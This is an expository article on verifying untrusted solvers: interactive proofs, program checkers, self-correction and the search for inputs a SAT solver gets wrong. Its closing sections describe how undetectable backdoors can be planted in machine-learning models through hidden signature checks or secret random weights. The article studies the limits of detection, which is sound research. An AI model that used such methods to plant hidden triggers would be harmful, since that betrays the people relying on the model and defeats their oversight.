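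All six messages pass the addition test. In the false exchange, for instance, the first message has the values 2 and 3, which add up to 5. After the third round no variables are left, and the tester computes g(3, 5, 2) = (−7)(4) = −28 directly from the formula. The true exchange also ended in −28, but the false one ended in 2, so the tester rejects the false one.

A false total gets into trouble in the first round. The correct polynomial adds up to 4, so a box that has stated 5 must send a different one. Two different polynomials of degree 2 or less agree at no more than two points, and the tester's number is one of those with probability at most 2/1,000. Otherwise the carried-over value is wrong, and the box has a new false total to defend. In the other two rounds the degree is at most 1, so the risk is at most 1/1,000 each time. The false total survives with probability at most 0.4%. (The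 tester must also reject any message whose degree is too high.)

If the tester picked only zeros and ones, the protocol would be much weaker. The false first message, 2 + 2X − X², agrees with the correct one at X = 0. The tester would pick 0 half the time, and the box could then pass by sending correct messages from that point on.

For larger formulas, the tester does all the arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime larger than 2ⁿ, where n is the number of variables. This keeps the numbers manageable and ensures that different counts leave different remainders. With 100 variables and 400 three-variable clauses, the box sends 100 polynomials containing about 40,000 digits in total. The tester doesn't have to check any of the 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, and it accepts a false count with probability below one in 10²⁷.

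### How much power the box needs

An honest box needs a lot of computing power to follow the sum-check protocol. To write its first message for a formula with 100 variables, the box needs the sum of g over the 2^99 ways to set the other 99 variables. The ability to solve SAT may not be enough to compute this sum.

The example formula has only two variables in each clause, and an ordinary program can decide in polynomial time whether any formula of that kind has a solution. But Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that counting the solutions of such formulas is as hard as counting the solutions of SAT formulas in general. Seinosuke Toda later proved that a box that could do this counting could be used to solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy quickly.

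A box could decide every SAT formula correctly and still fail the protocol. Failure would refute a claim that the box can count solutions, but not that it can solve SAT. It is a long-standing open question whether unsatisfiability has an interactive proof in which the prover needs only a SAT solver.

A single assignment may not be enough to certify an answer to a game or another problem in PSPACE. For example, it can't certify that for every x there is a y such that exactly one of them is true, because the right y depends on x. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* describes a certificate that consists of a circuit that computes y from x (here, "not x") and a proof that the circuit's choice always works. For a long game, the circuit would have to contain a complete winning strategy, which may be far too large to write down.

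Interaction avoids this problem. Soon after the sum-check protocol appeared, Adi Shamir extended it to formulas with any number of alternating quantifiers. If a and b are the values at 0 and 1, "for all" becomes ab and "there is" becomes a + b − ab. Each step can double the degree of the polynomials, which would soon make the messages exponentially long, so Shamir first rewrote the formula to keep the degrees low.

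IP, the class of problems for which a polynomial-time tester can verify a "yes" through an interactive proof, has been proved equal to PSPACE. In such a proof, a true claim from an honest box always or very probably passes, and a false claim almost always fails, whatever the box does. Swapping the yes and no answers to a PSPACE problem gives another PSPACE problem, so a tester can also verify every "no".

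The theorem also limits what a tester can verify this way. A program with polynomial memory and enough time can go through every possible exchange and work out the best replies a box could give, so every problem with an interactive proof is in PSPACE. If EXPTIME is larger than PSPACE, as most theorists expect, then no protocol of this kind can verify every position in generalised chess with unlimited game length, even if the box plays perfectly. A tester who can question two entangled boxes separately can verify more.

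The hardest problems in PSPACE don't have the mismatch that affects SAT. Computing the messages an honest prover would send is itself a task in PSPACE, so a box that solves such a problem can be used, through reductions, to produce them. A seller whose box plays a PSPACE-complete board game perfectly should therefore be able to pass the protocol. But each exchange checks only one position, and the tester has to run a new one, with new random numbers, for the next.

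## Checking a program against its own other answers

A box's answer about one position in a PSPACE-complete game can be checked against its answers about other positions. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan generalize this idea in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (1995), which describes a method called a program checker. A checker takes one input and the box's answer to it, and may run the box on other inputs before deciding whether to accept that answer.

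### What a checker promises

Let f be the function the seller says the box computes, and let P(x) be the box's answer on input x. A program checker for f is a randomized polynomial-time program that can query the box and then outputs "correct" or "faulty".

| What the box is like | What the checker must print for x |
|---|---|
| Right on every input | "correct", with high probability |
| Wrong on x | "faulty", with high probability |
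| Right on x but wrong on some other input | either |

In *On Checkers, Self-Testers, and Self-Debuggers*, Mori and Itoh require a probability of at least 2/3 in the first two cases. A tester can bring this probability as close to 1 as they like by running the checker repeatedly and taking a majority vote.

In the last row, the checker may print either output because it relies on the box's other answers. If one of those is wrong, the checker may be unable to confirm that P(x) is right. It can then print "faulty" even though P(x) is right, and this is still true of the box, which is wrong on another input. Computational Complexity's *Is Satisfiability Checkable?* (2004) words this output as "P incorrectly computes x on some input". The output "correct" applies only to x, so the checker may print it for a box that is wrong on a billion other inputs.

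A US National Science Foundation grant abstract on Grantome contrasts checking with the older approaches of proving a program correct, which is hard, and testing it, which gives no mathematical guarantee. Nobody outside the company can prove a black box correct, because they can't read its code. Testing in advance bounds the error rate for one distribution of inputs, whereas a checker works on the customer's own input at the time of use and needs no distribution. The checker's author has to understand the problem but not the box, and the guarantee holds even if someone designed the box to fool the checker.

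Mori and Itoh assume that the box is static, meaning that its answer to a question never depends on earlier questions. This is a real restriction, because a box can have a memory.

For problems in P the definition is too easy to satisfy, because the checker can ignore the box and solve the problem itself. Blum and Kannan therefore also wanted the checker's running time to grow more slowly with input size than that of the program it checks.

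### Graphs and matrices

One small change turns the protocol for two graphs and a secret coin into a checker. Suppose the box answers that two graphs are not isomorphic. The checker tosses a coin to pick one of them, renumbers its vertices at random, and asks the box whether the result is isomorphic to the first graph. The answer should be "yes" if the coin picked the first graph and "no" if it picked the second. If the two graphs are in fact isomorphic, each round detects the box's error with probability 1/2, as before.

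If the box answers that the graphs *are* isomorphic, the checker looks for the renumbering. It attaches the same unusual tail to point 1 of the first graph and to some point of the second, and asks the box whether the graphs are still isomorphic. When the answer is "yes", it matches those two points and moves on to point 2. At the end it checks the whole renumbering. In both cases the box only has to answer questions about graph isomorphism, which the seller claims it can do.

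A tester can check a program's matrix multiplication without asking the program any further questions. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a claimed product C of two n × n matrices A and B without multiplying A by B. The tester picks a list r of n random zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C = AB, the two must match.

Suppose matrix A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product AB has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the box gives 51 as the last entry.

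| r | A(Br) | Cr | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | caught |

Each round misses a wrong product with probability at most one half. Suppose the entry in row i and column j is wrong. Switching the jth entry of r from 0 to 1 adds the true value to the ith entry of A(Br) and the wrong value to the ith entry of Cr, so these entries can't be equal both before and after the switch. Twenty rounds miss an error with probability below one in a million. For n = 10,000, they take about six billion multiplications, compared with a trillion for the school method.

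Cleverer methods need fewer than n³ multiplications, and for decades many theorists conjectured that the best would take barely more than n². If they were right, checking would save little work on very large matrices. In November 2026 OpenAI released a paper, with part of the proof in Lean, claiming that the best possible exponent is 9/4. Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) explains that this would make the conjecture false. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports that the Lean proof passed two separate checkers after an independent rebuild. If 9/4 is the best possible exponent, Freivalds's check, at about 3n² operations a round, takes fewer operations than any method of multiplying large enough matrices.

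### Repairing a box that is sometimes wrong

Freivalds's check can detect a wrong answer but doesn't supply the right one. In 1990 Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed that for some functions a tester can get right answers on every input from a box that is usually but not always right.

Suppose a box is meant to compute f(x), the last three digits of 7x, for whole numbers x from 0 to 999. If we keep only the last three digits of every sum, then f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for all x and y. Functions with this property are called linear. Suppose the box is wrong only on the numbers from 0 to 9, which are 1% of the inputs and the only ones the customer cares about.

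To find f(5), the customer picks a random number r and asks the box for f(5 + r) and f(r) instead. With r = 412, the box gives 919 for f(417) and 884 for f(412). The difference is 35, which is the correct value of f(5).

Since r is equally likely to be any of the thousand numbers, so is 5 + r. Each question therefore has a 1% chance of hitting a bad input, and the chance that at least one does is at most 2%. The argument works for any x and any set of ten bad inputs. If every bad answer spoils the difference, the risk for x = 500 is exactly 2%, because r must avoid 0 to 9 and 500 to 509. For x = 5 the two ranges overlap and the risk is 1.5%, whereas the box got f(5) wrong every time it was asked directly.

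If the customer repeats this with 11 random values of r and takes the most common result, that result can be wrong only if at least six of the 11 are wrong. The chance of that is below one in 30 million. Eleven repetitions take 22 questions.

The customer still needs to know that the box is wrong on only about 1% of inputs. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's self-test estimates the error rate without any known answers. The tester picks random x and y and checks whether the box's answers satisfy f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y). A box that is wrong on 1% of inputs fails at most 3% of these checks.

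Conversely, if the box fails a fraction δ of the checks and δ is below 2/9, it agrees with a single linear function on all but at most a fraction 2δ of inputs. If 600 random pairs produce no failures, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that δ is below 0.5%, and therefore that the box agrees with some linear function on more than 99% of inputs.

Don Coppersmith found a box that shows why the limit is 2/9. It takes numbers from 0 to 998, with 0 following 998, and rounds each to the nearest multiple of three. The check fails only when x and y are both one above a multiple of three or both one below, which happens 2/9 of the time. Yet no linear function agrees with this box on more than a third of inputs.

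A box that multiplies by 8 instead of 7 passes every linearity check, so the tester must also find out which linear function the box computes. Finding f(1) is enough, because a linear function on these numbers is always multiplication by f(1). The tester calculates f(1) several times as f(1 + r) − f(r) and compares it with 7.

The self-test doesn't work if the box can remember earlier questions. Such a box could answer x and y with random numbers, then answer x + y with the sum of those numbers, and pass without computing the function. The tester can guard against this by resetting the box between questions or by using copies that can't communicate. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026) restates the theorem behind using separate copies, which is that several provers that can't communicate can prove the same statements as one memoryless oracle.

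### The permanent

The permanent of a square matrix is the sum of all products that take exactly one entry from each row and each column. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), it is 1·4 + 2·3 = 10. If rows stand for workers, columns stand for jobs, and each entry is 1 if the worker can do the job and 0 if not, the permanent counts the ways to give each worker a different job they can do. For a 20 × 20 matrix, the sum has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. There are faster methods than adding them one by one, but nobody knows a polynomial-time one. Valiant proved that computing the permanent is as hard as counting the solutions of SAT formulas.

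Lipton's method extends the same idea from linear functions to polynomials such as the permanent. All arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime, here 101. To find the permanent of an n × n matrix A, the tester picks a random matrix R and asks the box for the permanents of A + R, A + 2R, and so on up to A + (n + 1)R. The permanent of A + tR is a polynomial in t of degree at most n, so n + 1 values determine it. Its value at t = 0 is the permanent of A.

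For the matrix above, suppose R has rows (5, 1) and (2, 7).

| t | Rows of A + tR | Permanent | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 3), (5, 11) | 81 | 81 |
| 2 | (11, 4), (7, 18) | 226 | 24 |
| 3 | (16, 5), (9, 25) | 445 | 41 |

For a polynomial of degree 2, the value at 0 is three times the value at 1, minus three times the value at 2, plus the value at 3. This gives 243 − 72 + 41 = 212, which leaves a remainder of 10, the correct value.

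Whatever A is, each matrix in the table, taken separately, is a uniformly random matrix of remainders. A 1% error rate therefore becomes at most 3% for a 2 × 2 matrix, which needs three questions. But a 50 × 50 matrix needs 51 questions, so the bound rises to 51% and is useless. With an error rate of 0.1%, the bound is 5.1%, and repeating the calculation with new random matrices and taking the majority answer can reduce the error further. In 1992, Peter Gemmell and Madhu Sudan improved on this by fitting the polynomial in a way that tolerates wrong values. If the prime is large enough, their method works with a box that is right on only slightly more than half of all matrices.

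The tester can estimate the box's error rate by working up from small matrices. The permanent of a 1 × 1 matrix is its only entry. For a larger matrix, the tester can multiply each entry in the top row by the permanent of the matrix left after deleting that entry's row and column, then add the products. Once the box has passed at one size, the tester can use its corrected answers as the smaller permanents when checking random matrices of the next size.

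A self-test and a corrector together make a checker. The checker runs the self-test, prints "faulty" if the box fails, and otherwise computes the corrected answer for x and compares it with P(x).

### When errors can hide

Both corrections depend on random self-reducibility. A problem has this property if a tester can work out the answer for any input from the answers for other, random inputs. Each of these inputs, taken separately, must have a distribution that doesn't depend on the original input. The box can't do badly on one special group of inputs without also doing badly on random ones.

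Without this property, a box's errors can all fall on questions that random testing almost never picks. Mori and Itoh construct an extreme case from a one-way permutation g, a one-way function that scrambles n-bit strings and never sends two to the same result. Each question has three n-bit parts, y, p and z. If z contains a 1, the answer is always "no". If z is all zeros, the answer is "yes" exactly when the secret string that g scrambles into y has an odd number of 1s in the positions that p marks.

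A program can ignore y and p, answer "no" when z contains a 1 and "yes" otherwise, and be wrong on fewer than one in 2ⁿ questions. If this problem had a self-corrector, it would turn that program into one that is right on every question. Asking the corrected program about one position at a time would then reveal the secret string, which contradicts the assumption that g is hard to undo.

The same problem has an easy checker, though. It queries the box about each position, assembles the secret string, applies g to confirm that the result is y, and then answers the original question itself. So a problem can be checkable even if it has no corrector. For SAT, Bogdanov and Trevisan's result, described earlier, is evidence against non-adaptive self-correctors but doesn't rule out a checker.

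### Which problems have checkers

Blum and Kannan proved that a decision problem has a checker exactly when its "yes" answers and its "no" answers both have interactive proofs in which an honest box only has to answer instances of that problem. The box must also be static, meaning that its answer to a query cannot depend on earlier queries.

If such proofs exist, the checker plays the tester in the proof that matches the box's answer and uses the box to produce the prover's replies. Conversely, a tester can turn a checker into an interactive proof by sending the checker's questions to the prover. The tester accepts "yes" for x if the prover's answer to x is "yes" and the checker prints "correct".

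Computational Complexity lists graph isomorphism, the permanent, and all PSPACE-complete and EXPTIME-complete problems as checkable. The last group includes generalised chess. In an interactive proof, the prover can adapt its answers to earlier questions, and if EXPTIME is larger than PSPACE, no single prover of this kind can convince a tester about every chess position. This limit does not apply to a static box, which cannot adapt its answers, so the tester can catch inconsistencies more easily.

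Fortnow (2026) recalls in *Open No More* that when he finished his thesis in 1989, nobody knew whether several provers could prove more than a single prover could. A year later he, László Babai and Carsten Lund showed that several provers can prove the "yes" answers to any problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have certificates of up to exponential length. For chess, the provers' honest replies take at most exponential time to compute, so a perfect chess box can supply them if the questions are translated into chess positions. A buyer who can't play chess could therefore check a static box's verdict on any position in polynomial time, not counting the box's own time, although the extra questions may involve much larger boards.

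Some problems are too hard to have checkers. According to *Identifying an Honest EXP^NP Oracle Among Many* (Hirahara, 2015), every checkable problem is in both NEXP and coNEXP, so halting and other undecidable problems have no checkers. *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (2011) says that SUCCINCT 3SAT, a decidable problem in which a small circuit describes an exponentially long formula, also "doesn't seem to have a program checker". It is NEXP-complete, so a checker for it would imply that NEXP equals coNEXP.

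### Is SAT checkable?

Problems don't always become less checkable as they get harder. SAT is far easier than generalised chess, yet it is the best-known problem for which nobody knows whether a checker exists. The answer is the same for every NP-complete problem, because when two problems reduce to each other, a checker for one can check the other by translating its questions, a result Hirahara credits to Richard Beigel.

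Anyone can write a program that solves SAT by trying every assignment, but nobody has found a checker for SAT. So far, this is a counterexample to the NSF abstract's claim that designing a checker is only as difficult as designing an algorithm.

A tester can use self-reduction to check a box's answer of "satisfiable", but an answer of "unsatisfiable" is harder to check. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) gives the standard proof, which uses sum-check to show that the number of satisfying assignments is zero. To give this proof, the box must be able to count solutions, not just decide whether any exist. A SAT solver can help a tester estimate how many solutions a formula has, but sum-check needs exact totals. In 2004, all known proofs seemed to need a prover that could count solutions, or at least find the remainder when the count is divided by some fixed number. No known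 proof worked with a prover limited to the power of the polynomial hierarchy.

Other protocols try to reduce the prover's work by following what real solvers do. *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (2024) describes one whose prover is competitive with Davis–Putnam, a decision procedure based on a restricted form of resolution. The 2026 multi-prover protocol certifies resolution refutations, and its designers have built a proof-of-concept version. These protocols could suit a seller willing to add a prover to the solver, but they can't check a box that prints only "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable".

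The question seems to have no published answer as of December 2026. Hirahara described it as unresolved in 2015, and none of the titles in Fortnow's selection from OpenAI's October release concerns it. As Computational Complexity notes, the later algorithm that refuted the exponential time hypothesis also counts solutions in about the time it takes to decide whether there are any. That running time is still far more than polynomial, and the algorithm doesn't show how a tester could get an exact count from a box that only decides SAT.

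A proof that SAT has no checker would also prove P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, a checker could solve the formula without consulting the box.

### Two boxes, one of them honest

A tester with two SAT boxes can do better if at least one of them answers every formula correctly. Hirahara calls a procedure for this situation a selector.

One of the two boxes is reliable, so if they agree on a formula, their answer is right. If they disagree, the tester uses self-reduction on the box that answered "satisfiable". If this produces an assignment that works, the formula is satisfiable. Otherwise the box has contradicted itself, so the other box is the reliable one and the formula is unsatisfiable. For a formula with n variables, this takes about n extra questions and no counting.

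The method extends to many boxes. The tester repeatedly picks two that disagree about the formula and eliminates the one the selector rejects, until all the remaining boxes agree. With 100 boxes this takes at most 99 eliminations. Selectors also exist for some problems that probably have no checker. Hirahara constructs them for the hardest problems that can be solved in exponential time with the help of a SAT solver.

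The selector depends mostly on the assumption that one box is always right, which a buyer may have little reason to believe. OpFuzz found wrong verdicts in both Z3 and CVC4. If two boxes share a fault and both answer "unsatisfiable" for a formula that has a solution, the selector accepts their answer without further queries.

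## Finding the inputs on which a claimed solver fails

A fault that two boxes share goes unnoticed until someone finds a formula that exposes it, and random tests may never include one. For SAT, a tester who has the solver's program can search for such a formula deliberately, using the solver itself in the search. Gutfreund and colleagues proved that if a polynomial-time program fails to solve SAT, an efficient procedure can use the program's code to produce at most three formulas, at least one of which the program gets wrong.

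### Turning the solver on itself

If a solver B prints only "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", the obvious question to ask it, whether B is wrong on some formula of length n, may not be in NP. When B wrongly calls a formula satisfiable, a certificate for the mistake has to show that no assignment satisfies it.

Gutfreund and colleagues get around this with self-reduction. They build a search program S that asks B about a formula and then fixes the variables one at a time, following B's answers. A run of S can end in three ways:

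- S finds an assignment and confirms that it works.
- S prints "no", because B called the original formula unsatisfiable.
- S finds a contradiction. B called some formula satisfiable, but unsatisfiable both with the next variable true and with it false, so at least one of these three answers is wrong. Or the search reached a complete assignment that doesn't work, and B has called a plainly false formula satisfiable.

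S never prints an assignment that doesn't work, so it can fail only by finding no assignment for a satisfiable formula. Deciding whether S fails on some formula of length n is a problem in NP. The certificate is such a formula with a satisfying assignment, and a verifier can check it by running S on the formula.

Since SAT is NP-complete, the tester can construct a formula φₙ that is satisfiable exactly when S misses a formula of length n. The variables of φₙ represent the missed formula, its assignment and the steps that S and B carry out on it. Suppose that S misses such a formula and the tester runs S on φₙ.

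| Result of running S on φₙ | Where B is wrong |
|---|---|
| "No" | On φₙ, which is satisfiable |
| A contradiction | On at least one of the formulas in the contradiction, of which there are at most three |
| An assignment | The assignment contains a satisfiable formula x that S misses. The tester runs S on x. If the result is "no", B is wrong on x. Otherwise it is a contradiction, and B is wrong on at least one of at most three formulas |

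A solver that answers "unsatisfiable" to everything longer than 1,000 symbols falls in the first row, because φₙ is much longer than the formulas it describes. A solver that always answers "satisfiable" will usually lead the search to an assignment that doesn't satisfy the formula, which contradicts the solver's answers.

The last row covers a solver that random tests would almost never catch. Suppose B is wrong about only one formula, a secret satisfiable one of 1,000 symbols, and that S misses it as a result. B answers correctly about φ₁₀₀₀ and all its simplified versions, so the search succeeds and prints the secret formula.

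### When the tester can be sure

The procedure works only at lengths where S misses something, and the tester doesn't know those lengths in advance. If S misses nothing at length n, φₙ has no solution and "no" is the right answer. So when B answers "no", the tester can't tell whether it is wrong without solving φₙ. A contradiction proves that at least one of the answers was wrong, but doesn't show which.

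If P ≠ NP, S misses formulas at infinitely many lengths, because a fast solver with only finitely many mistakes could be repaired with a table of corrections. But the first miss could be at length 10^100. Vereshchagin (2011), in *An improving on Gutfreund, Shaltiel, and Ta-Shma's paper*, replaces "infinitely many n" with "all n" under the stronger assumption that, for some fixed c, every fast randomized search program fails on some formula between length n and length n^c.

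In *Hard instances for satisfiability and quasi-one-way functions*, Bogdanov, Talwar and Wan (2009) gave an algorithm that, for infinitely many lengths, produces a formula that the solver calls unsatisfiable together with an assignment that satisfies it. Anyone can use the assignment to confirm that the solver's "no" is wrong. They assume that SAT has no fast randomized algorithm that never calls an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable.

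A buyer whose formulas all have 1,000 symbols would like an error among those, but Pich and Santhanam (2023), in *Towards P ≠ NP from Extended Frege lower bounds*, point out that Bogdanov, Talwar and Wan's method does not guarantee the length of the formula it finds. An efficient method that finds an error at the same length as the buyer's formulas exists if there are one-way functions and some problem solvable in exponential time needs very large circuits. Whether weaker assumptions are enough is an open question.

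### How often the solver is wrong

Running the procedure and picking one of its three formulas at random also gives a distribution on which the solver does badly. At the input lengths where the procedure works, a deterministic solver is wrong at least a third of the time.

Gutfreund and colleagues prove a rate of 1/6 instead, because their definition requires every formula in Dₙ to have length n, and the procedure's formulas can have length n or the much greater length of φₙ. Their sampler therefore runs the procedure for n and also for the smaller number whose φ has length n, which gives up to six formulas to choose from. So unless P = NP, no fast deterministic program is right more than 5/6 of the time on every samplable distribution.

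For solvers that toss coins, they prove a rate of only 3%. Such a solver may answer a formula wrongly 51% of the time and correctly 49% of the time, so picking the formula it fails on from the three catches it only about half the time. Vereshchagin calculates that the original method gives a rate just under 1/6 if the lengths may vary, and shows how to raise it to just under 1/3.

Vereshchagin's sampler first measures how consistently the solver answers each of the three formulas. If the solver gives its usual answer to one of them less than two thirds of the time, the sampler prints that formula, since the solver will be wrong on it about a third of the time or more, whichever answer is right. Otherwise the sampler is more likely to print a less consistent formula. Suppose the solver gives its usual answer 80% of the time on the first formula and always on the other two. The sampler then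 prints the first with probability 5/11 and each of the others with probability 3/11. If only the usual answer to the first is wrong, the error rate is 5/11 × 0.8 = 4/11. If only the usual answer to the second is wrong, the error rate is 5/11 × 0.2 + 3/11, which is also 4/11.

A solver that answers "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable" by tossing a coin has an error rate of 1/2 on any distribution, so 1/2 is the highest error rate anyone could hope to prove. Nobody had closed the gap between 1/3 and 1/2 when Vereshchagin wrote.

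### Testing without the code

The tester can't write φₙ without B's program, because the formula describes B's calculation. A crude workaround is to guess the program. If the box runs an ordinary program of 1,000 bits within a known time limit, a random guess is right with probability 2^−1000. This probability doesn't shrink as n grows, so in theory it counts as a constant, but it is too small to be useful in practice.

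Atserias (2005), in *Non-uniform Hardness for NP via Black-Box Adversaries*, gives a method that only queries the box. The tester must know how large a circuit is needed to reproduce the box's answers on formulas of length n. If the box runs an ordinary program, the tester can work this out from a limit on its running time.

The method adapts a learning algorithm that Nader Bshouty and colleagues published in 1996. The tester keeps a collection of formulas, and in each round it

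1. draws many circuits of the permitted size at random from those that are right about every formula in the collection;
2. combines them into a larger circuit C that takes a majority vote;
3. writes a formula that is satisfiable exactly when C is wrong about some formula of length n, and puts it to the box.

The tester can write this last formula because it knows C's design. Atserias assumes that SAT has no small circuits, so at infinitely many lengths every small circuit C gets some formula wrong. If the box answers "unsatisfiable" at one of these lengths, it is wrong. If it answers "satisfiable", self-reduction leads either to a contradiction in the box's answers or to a formula that C gets wrong, which the tester adds to the collection.

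At least half of the circuits that voted are wrong about the new formula. They were a random sample, so the formula very probably also rules out a large share of all the remaining circuits. *Proving SAT does not have Small Circuits*, by Fortnow, Pavan and Sengupta, uses a vote among 36n circuits and shows that this removes at least a third of the remaining circuits. If there were 2^1000 circuits at the start, 1,710 such rounds would leave none. But one of the original circuits gives the same answers as the box, so the box must be wrong about some formula in the collection.

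Drawing the circuits in the first step is also a hard problem, and the tester uses the box for that too. The box may answer these extra questions wrongly, so they must be included among the possible failing inputs. The tester therefore produces a polynomial number of formulas instead of three, and the method works only with a certain probability.

OpenAI's algorithm for 3-SAT is too slow to contradict Atserias's assumption. Atserias left open whether a tester could work if the box's running time and circuit size were unlimited.

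### A fixed list of test formulas

Fortnow and colleagues use the same kind of elimination to show that if SAT has no circuits of size n^(k+2) at length n, then there is a single list of polynomially many satisfiable formulas of that length on which every circuit of size n^k fails at least once. They count a circuit as correct on a formula only if it outputs a satisfying assignment, so it can't pass by always printing "satisfiable".

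The list would make an excellent test, because anyone could run a box on it and check the assignments, and a box that passed could not be equivalent to a circuit of size n^k. However, the method for finding the list uses randomness and a reliable SAT solver, which the tester doesn't have.

Publishing such a list would also let a seller use the FooledYou trick and pass by storing an assignment for each formula in a table. The theorem would still hold, because the table would have to be larger than n^k. The list must therefore contain at least roughly n^(k−1) formulas, since a table for a shorter list would fit into a circuit of size n^k.

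### Two meanings of "black box"

Gutfreund and Ta-Shma (2006), in *New connections between derandomization, worst-case complexity and average-case complexity*, proved a result that at first seems to rule out Atserias's method. It concerns reductions that turn a box that solves SAT well on average, for a suitable distribution, into a solver for every formula. If a black-box reduction with all its questions fixed in advance could match the original result, unsatisfiable formulas would have proofs of only slightly more than polynomial length, checkable by circuits of similar size. Most complexity theorists doubt that such proofs exist.

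They explain that "black-box" normally combines two properties:

- the reduction uses only the box's answers and never its code;
- the reduction works for every box whose answers are good enough, even if no program could compute those answers.

The original reduction is the search program S, which has the first property because it only queries B. The proof that S works, however, uses B's code. To produce formulas that B gets wrong, the proof writes B's computation into φₙ. This step requires B to be an efficient program, so the reduction lacks the second property.

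The impossibility result applies only to reductions with both properties. Its proof follows Feigenbaum and Fortnow's argument, described earlier, in which a prover with unlimited computing power replaces the box. Atserias's result doesn't require reading the code but still assumes a limit on the box's power, so it is compatible with the impossibility result.

### A box that no small circuit imitates

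The limit on the box's power matters most for boxes claimed to be the most powerful. Suppose a box uses unknown physics to solve SAT, and no small circuit could reproduce its answers. Suppose also that its maker has rigged it to answer "unsatisfiable" for one secret, randomly chosen ten-variable formula that is satisfiable.

There is no program to write into φₙ. Atserias's elimination doesn't help either, because the box's answers don't match any of the circuits it rules out. No method that relies only on the box's answers can find the fault reliably, because every answer is the same as a perfect box's until the tester happens to ask about the secret formula. At least 2^840 of the 3-SAT formulas with ten variables are satisfiable, so a million questions would find the secret one with probability below one in 10^246.

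Atserias's guarantee therefore covers only boxes that an ordinary circuit could replace. If SAT has no small circuits, no such box solves SAT, and the method finds evidence of this. Correct answers on every suspect input would be some evidence that a box is more powerful than such circuits, but self-reduction can confirm only the "satisfiable" answers.

### How large the formulas become

Even with the code, the original procedure is far too slow for most solvers. Suppose B takes n² steps on a formula of length n, and the tester looks for mistakes on formulas with 1,000 symbols and 100 variables. Each call to B takes a million steps, and S makes up to about 200 calls, so φₙ has to describe about 200 million steps. If each step takes ten symbols, which is optimistic, φₙ has about two billion symbols.

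The tester must then run S on φₙ. A single call to B on a formula of that length takes 4 × 10¹⁸ steps, or about 127 years at a billion steps a second, and the search could need hundreds of millions of calls.

If B took only n steps, φₙ would have two million symbols and each call would take two milliseconds. With one variable for each step of the calculation, the whole search would take about 13 minutes. The difference is so large because B's running time affects both the length of φₙ and the time B takes to process it. In Gutfreund and colleagues' bound, a solver that takes n^a steps leads to a procedure that takes n^(d·a²) steps, for some constant d.

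The calculation would be easier for smaller values of n, but a good solver is least likely to be wrong at those lengths. Tools such as OpFuzz are much more practical for finding bugs in real solvers, although they aren't guaranteed to find any.

### Differences that no efficient tester can find

For other kinds of program, a tester may be unable to find a planted fault even with the code. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company secretly adds a backdoor to the model, a hidden mechanism that lets the company get any application approved by changing a few details.

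The first, simple version works like the combination lock described earlier. The company divides the input bits into, say, 100 groups and secretly assigns "odd" or "even" to each group. The model misbehaves only if the number of 1s in every group matches this pattern. An application unrelated to the pattern matches it with probability 2^−100, but the company can make any application match by changing at most one bit in each group. Someone who opens the model can read the pattern and do the same.

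Goldwasser and colleagues then replace the pattern with a digital signature, which is produced with a secret key and checked with a public key. The altered model treats part of its input as a message and part as a signature, and misbehaves only if the signature is valid. The model contains only the public key, so finding an input on which it differs from the original would require forging a signature. Even a tester who has the code of both models can't do this efficiently. The result holds for any model if one-way functions exist.

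A tester who reads the code may still notice that the model checks signatures. A second construction hides the backdoor even from this tester. It works for certain simple networks with one hidden layer, whose first layer consists of random numbers. The company trains the network honestly but chooses the random numbers so that they contain a secret. For one type of network, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that telling these numbers from ordinary random numbers is as hard as approximating certain lattice problems in the worst case. This backdoor is easier to copy than the first, because the company triggers it by adding the same secret to every input. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can work out the secret.

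### Why SAT is different

Whether two programs differ on some input is a question in NP, since anyone can check such an input by running both programs. A SAT solver is supposed to answer every question in NP, so the tester can ask it about its own faults. A loan model can't answer questions like this, so the tester has to find the input without the model's help.

Suppose a seller hides a signature check in a SAT solver and the tester has the code. The tester can write a formula that is satisfiable exactly when some input carries a valid signature, and run the search program S on it. If the search succeeds, the assignment contains an input that triggers the backdoor. If the search fails, at least one of the solver's answers was wrong, because the formula has a solution. Either result is evidence against the claim that the solver is right about every formula.

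The tester may still not find the planted fault. If signatures are secure, no fast solver can forge one, so the search will fail and reveal some other mistake. The solver almost certainly made that mistake before the seller altered it, because otherwise the tester would have found an input on which the two versions differ. The tester can therefore use Gutfreund and colleagues' theorem to refute a claim to solve SAT, but not to rule out tampering.

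### Later work on backdoors

The hidden-layer construction of 2022 applies only to small, artificial networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the construction needs a single layer of weights drawn from a known random distribution, which ordinary pre-trained models don't have. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the method to modern image classifiers. In one test, the trigger made an unaltered model mistake one type of blood cell for another 19% of the time and an altered model 96%, while overall accuracy stayed at 98%.

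Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a backdoor that even a tester with unlimited computing power could hardly detect. It works for deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, subject to some other conditions. The trainer knows a secret change that, when added to any input, leaves the output almost the same. Others can't find such a change efficiently under standard cryptographic assumptions. Honestly trained networks of this kind have such changes too, so there is almost no difference to detect.

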